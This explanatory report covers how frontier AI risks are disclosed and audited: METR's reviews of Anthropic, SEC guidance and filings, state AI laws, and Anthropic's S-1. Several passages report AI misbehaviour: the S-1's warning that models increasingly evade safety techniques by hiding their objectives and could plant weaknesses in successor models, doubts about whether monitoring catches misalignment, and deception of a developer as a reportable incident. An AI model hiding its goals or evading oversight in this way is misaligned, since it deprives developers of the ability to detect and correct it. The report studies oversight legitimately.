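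Trade secrets limit what the public can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have long made a similar complaint about segment reporting, which can show competitors where a company earns its profits. A confidential audit works in finance because the public knows the rules that turn invoices into a profit figure, so it does not need to see every invoice. When the measure is secret, readers must trust the reviewer's judgment, and METR acknowledged that its readers had to do so more than was ideal.

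Rare disasters are a harder problem, and openness would not solve it. Accounts mainly record what has happened. Accountants also estimate some future losses, such as the share of a bank's loans that will go bad, but they base those estimates on decades of defaults, and there may be no past cases of an AI catastrophe to work from.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an event has never occurred in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If a developer found no catastrophes in 481 million transcripts, the number that Anthropic scanned, the rate could still be as high as one in 160 million, or about six catastrophes in the next billion conversations. This calculation also assumes that the next model will behave like the last one. Regulators would learn more from near misses, such as the four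 break-ins at Anthropic, because they show which safeguards failed and happen often enough to study.

### The SEC's approach to business metrics

Many of these difficulties also affect figures such as active customers and same-store sales, which GAAP does not define but investors follow closely. In January 2020 the SEC published guidance on these "key performance indicators". Under the guidance, a company that reports one should define the metric and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful and how managers use it. The company should also disclose the underlying estimates and assumptions if the metric would mislead without them. If the company changes its method, it should describe the change, the reasons for it and its effects, and it may need to recalculate earlier figures.

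Under these rules, Service A would have to say that it divides by messages, and readers could convert the figure themselves. It might also have to disclose its detection rate, if it knew the rate. But the guidance would not make Services A and B use the same definition. Auditors also do not normally give an opinion on these metrics, which appear outside the audited accounts. SEC staff still regularly ask companies how they calculate the metrics and compare them between periods, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season* (2026).

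For AI, the guidance would be a sensible start. It would let outsiders follow one company over time, which is a more modest goal than ranking companies but often enough to show that something is getting worse. Partnership on AI's *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI* likewise argues that companies need guidance on applying existing reporting standards, not a new standard. So far, though, companies disclose few numbers to which such guidance could apply. The organization's *Companies are using AI more than ever* found that almost all corporate disclosure about AI's effects on people and society consists of principles, policies and other qualitative statements.

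### What the state laws require

Three states have made some AI reporting mandatory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also requires a public report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

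None of the three establishes common operating metrics. Under SB 53, for instance, each developer describes its own tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its framework. Developers may redact trade secrets from the published version but must keep the full version for five years.

Definitions of a reportable incident come closest to a common measure, but they are narrow. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The four break-ins at Anthropic might not have qualified, so the law could leave out the near misses that would be most useful to report.

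Without common metrics, the Illinois auditors will probably have to judge each developer largely by its own framework. They could report that a company ran the tests it promised, but a company with a vague framework would pass more easily. Auditors in the 1920s were in much the same position when they certified accounts that companies prepared by whatever methods they chose.

### What METR could confirm at Anthropic

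METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what such audits might achieve. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report's section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

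The reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. They could also compare the public report with the internal one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. But they described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and could not check the underlying records for what it had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

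An outside reader can still catch ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of METR's own tests.

Wider access produced a more important correction. Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*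 (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR is also less independent than a financial auditor has to be. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and that METR has disclosed social ties between its staff and AI companies and an office shared with some of their employees. Rules like those for accountants could deal with the ties, and a law could guarantee access. But any auditor would still face Cotra's objection that AI companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

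## What securities law makes AI companies disclose

In October 2025, Strauss and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project proposed that public companies cover AI in the regular reports they already file with the SEC, without waiting for common metrics. A company would report AI's material effects on its operations, customers and earnings, regardless of the model's capabilities. The project considers capability thresholds arbitrary, whereas courts and investors have worked with materiality for decades.

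### The October 2025 proposal

The plan copies the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. That rule requires companies to report material cyber incidents on Form 8-K and to describe in the 10-K how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees this work. The 8-K is due within four business days after the company decides that an incident is material. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding, but a company still investigating a break-in may take weeks to report it.

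The project proposes a similar 8-K item for AI, covering events such as a model mispricing loans, an outage that interrupts service, or the sudden loss of an outside model on which a product depends. Companies would report a change to a model only if it meaningfully affected the business. In a new section of the 10-K, they would explain where they use AI, who is responsible for it, how they test their systems, and how far they rely on a single cloud or model provider. Standard machine-readable tags would let analysts compare the answers.

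The SEC could start with guidance, which does not bind companies but influences what they file. The project would have companies track operating metrics internally. If the rate of harmful outputs or jailbreaks moved far from its usual level, a company's lawyers would consider whether to file an 8-K, though they would not decide based on the number alone. Each company would compare its figures only with its own past figures.

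According to the project, the cybersecurity rule has produced timelier and more comparable reports. The project also treats the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance as a model, but that guidance has a less encouraging record. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) notes that researchers had found an association between companies' warnings about cyber risk and later breaches. The association weakened after the guidance because companies began to include such warnings whatever their exposure. Guidance on AI could likewise lead companies to issue more warnings that are less informative to investors. An 8-K item is more likely to work because it covers events that have already happened.

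None of these duties would have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, because both were private. Before 2012, a company generally had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited" investors, a category based mainly on income and wealth. Employees who received their shares as pay no longer count. A special purpose vehicle, which pools money from many investors, counts as one shareholder.

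The project would count the investors behind each investment vehicle, narrow the exemption for employees, and make a company register once it had raised a set amount privately, such as $1 billion, or had 250 shareholders. Such a limit would have required Anthropic to register years before it went public. The company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But the SEC seems to be moving the other way. In September 2026 it took up proposals to give ordinary investors more access to private markets, which could make it even easier for companies to stay private.

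### What companies have disclosed about AI

To show that current filings leave out risks, the project collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies, dated November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all the news in them was commercial, such as new contracts, partnerships and financial results. Companies most often used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events, which the project takes as a sign that they did not know where AI news belonged. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, classified the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text, labeling 4,952 (two-thirds) positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral.

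The tone of the filings is weak evidence of a disclosure gap, because companies must report major contracts on Form 8-K and a new contract is usually good news. The project had no separate list of AI failures, so its data can't show how many material ones went unreported. Small companies dominate the data, and Amazon, the most frequent filer among the technology giants, made only 14 of the filings. The brief counts 7 securities class actions over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025, though it calls the rise "near exponential".

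In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks) from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. About a quarter of all companies named AI as a risk but did not mention it in their business description.

The researchers then read 444 statements about AI risk from a sample of 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or falling behind rivals, came up most often. The big technology companies tended to attribute societal harms to misuse by others. The researchers found no mention of AI's environmental harms, of people losing their livelihoods to AI, or of dangerous capabilities. Fifty companies is a small sample, and the study did not systematically measure how much of the language was boilerplate.

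*Whose Risks Count?* compares filings with a record of actual harms, which both of these studies lacked. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases. They sorted the incidents and the AI risks in SEC filings into the same 24 types, then checked whether the company that provided or used the system in each incident had disclosed that type of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

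Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 45 percent of these cases, added it afterwards in 5 percent, and did neither in the remaining half. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Filings by Google's parent, Alphabet, covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

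This difference runs through the whole dataset. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2 percent of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance and the centralization of power. Disclosure has improved greatly since 2024 for some kinds of harm and hardly at all for others:

| Kind of harm | Share undisclosed, earlier period | Share undisclosed since 2024 |
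|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

The test is generous because a general sentence about unreliable AI can count as disclosure of a specific later failure. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves. The databases also depend on press coverage. AI models did most of the sorting, although the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

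Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond SEC filings, examining 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. In the top 100, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk, and the estimate for the top 1,000 is 62 percent. Almost no company acknowledged the concentration of power or a race to build AI at the expense of safety, two of the risks that 272 experts rated most severe. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. A company can manage a risk without mentioning it in public, so these figures are a better measure of candor than of safety.

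### The 2026 listings

Both 2026 studies left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private. This was a serious gap, since the incident databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The gap began to close that year as AI companies went public. SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, listed in June. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26 and began trading on November 19. OpenAI was preparing to go public too. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on its offering.

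*Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* predicted that existing rules would make Anthropic disclose much of what the project wanted to know about the company's finances. The prediction was right on the main figures. In the S-1, Mowshowitz found a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The accounts also show a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to convertible notes that Anthropic had to value more highly as its share price rose. Because the accounts show both the cash flow and the loss, a reader can see that the loss did not come from running the business.

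Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it, so another of the project's questions was how much influence they have over it. SEC rules require companies to list shareholders who own more than 5 percent and to give details of most dealings above $120,000 with insiders and major shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states in its opening pages that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares that generally has no votes.

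No SEC form specifically requires the safety figures on the wish list, such as refusal rates and counts of harmful outputs. Anthropic's S-1 does devote about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risk factors, and the passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) are unusually specific. Anthropic warns that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could introduce weaknesses into future ones. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It adds that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Investors can learn from these warnings what could go wrong, but without figures they cannot track whether the problem is getting worse from year to year.

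Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, complains that the filing mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and the costs it would accept for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern, so Mowshowitz's criticism is about how much emphasis the filing gives these risks.

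Securities law gives Anthropic little reason to say more about the risk of human extinction. Even an unlikely event can be material if it is large enough, and extinction would surely qualify. But investors read a prospectus to choose between investments, and extinction would make every investment worthless. A short warning may also protect the company from lawsuits just as well as a detailed one.

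### Harm to people who are not investors

Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes a broader objection in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He says the filing covers catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power, but only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skill among people who rely on AI too much.

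He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the burdens its products place on others. For AI in the workplace, the company would have to state who checks the system's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

Chakravorti's examples show how hard it would be to define the scope of such a document. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content. None of these cases involved Anthropic's models. A standard would have to settle which harms to attribute to the developer and which to the customer who uses the model, and how either would learn of them.

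Congress set a precedent for this in 2010, when it began requiring mine operators to report safety violations in their SEC filings, whether or not the violations matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries fell afterwards. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that had to publish their emissions in annual reports and then cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers. In both cases the companies had something definite to report, because government inspectors already recorded mine violations and emissions have a common unit. Most social harms from AI are not recorded by inspectors and have no common unit.

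One defense of the existing system is that liability for false statements makes companies take more care over an SEC filing than over a voluntary report. This is a real advantage, but liability can also discourage candor. Anthropic, for example, tells investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Liability also doesn't help when a company leaves out a harm that would not matter to a reasonable investor.

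Another reply is that harm to others eventually costs the company money and so becomes material. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, an expense large enough to matter to investors. In September 2026 the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over possible dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Shareholders can also be at risk when harm to users leads to such an investigation.

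The incident data support this reply only in part. Companies now disclose the risk of discrimination, whose victims can complain, sue or leave, much more often. They still almost never disclose disinformation or the centralization of power, which rarely give any one person a claim. Allmendinger and colleagues did not observe what the incidents cost, so some undisclosed harms may have been expensive. Still, their explanation fits the pattern well and suggests that fines could improve disclosure without a change to securities law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for prohibited uses of AI.

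As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic also has duties that most companies do not. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware also requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people and that purpose. But Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. The law also lets only shareholders, not the people affected, sue to enforce the balance.

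The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives these duties some further support. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the board. But the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This also weakens the hope behind the project that disclosure will discipline AI companies through the market, because outside shareholders who dislike what they read can sell but cannot outvote the founders.

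### The SEC's current policy

The SEC has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI and relies on materiality instead. In June 2024 its staff said that existing requirements could already apply to AI, and that they would look for risks specific to each company and a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee went further, asking that companies define what they mean by AI, describe the board's oversight, and separately report material effects on their operations and on consumers. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that neither statement is binding.

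In late November 2026, President Trump said the SEC planned to make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (Bramwell, 2026). The committee wanted each company to explain what technology it was talking about, and a required term would not do that.

The SEC can still act against false statements. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports that the agency is examining what AI companies tell investors, amid fears of a bubble inflated by circular deals. David Woodcock, the enforcement director, said his main concern was accurate disclosure of material information, but did not name any company. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges of "AI washing", or misleading claims about their use of AI. The project wants more such cases,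 but the SEC's enforcement actions of all kinds fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026. The money it obtained fell from $8.2 billion to about $1.1 billion, although more than half of the 2024 amount came from a single cryptocurrency case. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) notes that the enforcement division's leaders say they do not measure success by these totals.

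The SEC is trying to reduce financial reporting requirements. It has proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, and Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* describes a plan to cut what they publish about executive pay. The SEC required only half-yearly reports from 1955 until 1970, when it switched to quarterly ones. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that giving companies a choice could make reporting less standardized. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that groups representing financial advisers and investment professionals opposed the half-yearly option because they expect wider information gaps and higher costs.

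Keep It Quarterly's campaign page, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), counts more than 200,000 public comments on the plan, 99 percent of them opposed. Such campaigns attract people who already object, so the percentage is a poor measure of what investors in general think. The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

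Frequent reporting matters more for a company that changes quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent in three months, so a six-month-old report would describe a much smaller business. The project puts less weight on how often companies report than on prompt reports of important events. It argued in 2025 that if quarterly reports disappeared, companies should owe investors fuller annual reports and more disclosure of events as they happen. (O'Reilly is an investor in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which campaigned for half-yearly reporting.) The SEC has proposed less frequent reports, but not the AI item on Form 8-K.
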